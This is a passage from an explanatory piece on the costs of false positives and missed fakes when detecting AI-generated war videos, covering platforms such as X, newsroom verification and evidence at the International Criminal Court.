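A platform makes millions of decisions with little time for each, so even a small false positive rate produces more wrong flags than people can review. After the war began, X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without a label. If X enforced that rule with a detector's score alone, a person who filmed a real strike through smoke could lose three months of that income. Missing a fake also does harm. An AI-generated video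 of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had 10 million views after 20 hours without a Community Note, and more than 12 million by the time it got one. A platform can reduce the harm from both kinds of error by attaching a label that it can easily withdraw, or by slowing the spread of a clip while someone checks it.

Newsrooms handle far fewer clips and can examine each one, but they are short of time. A GIJN guide for reporters notes that traditional fact-checking takes hours or days, while generating a fake takes minutes. An editor who believes a wrong flag may hold back genuine footage, or accuse a witness or another outlet of forgery. The accusation is worse, because a later correction reaches fewer people. Newsrooms also lose time to other people's wrong flags, as RTVE did, because they have to defend pictures they had already verified.

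A court has months or years and can question experts, so a single false score is less likely to decide a case, but it can still do damage. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about the International Criminal Court, notes that a false claim of fabrication can be useful even if it doesn't convince the judges. A commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order could claim that someone had cloned his voice. The claim might delay the trial, force the parties into an expensive dispute between experts, or reduce the weight the judges give to the video. A screenshot of a high detector score would make such a claim easier to raise, and the prosecution would have to answer it with the kinds of evidence that authenticated the café video, such as place, date and witnesses. Much of that evidence may no longer exist for an atrocity filmed years earlier by someone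 who has since died or fled.
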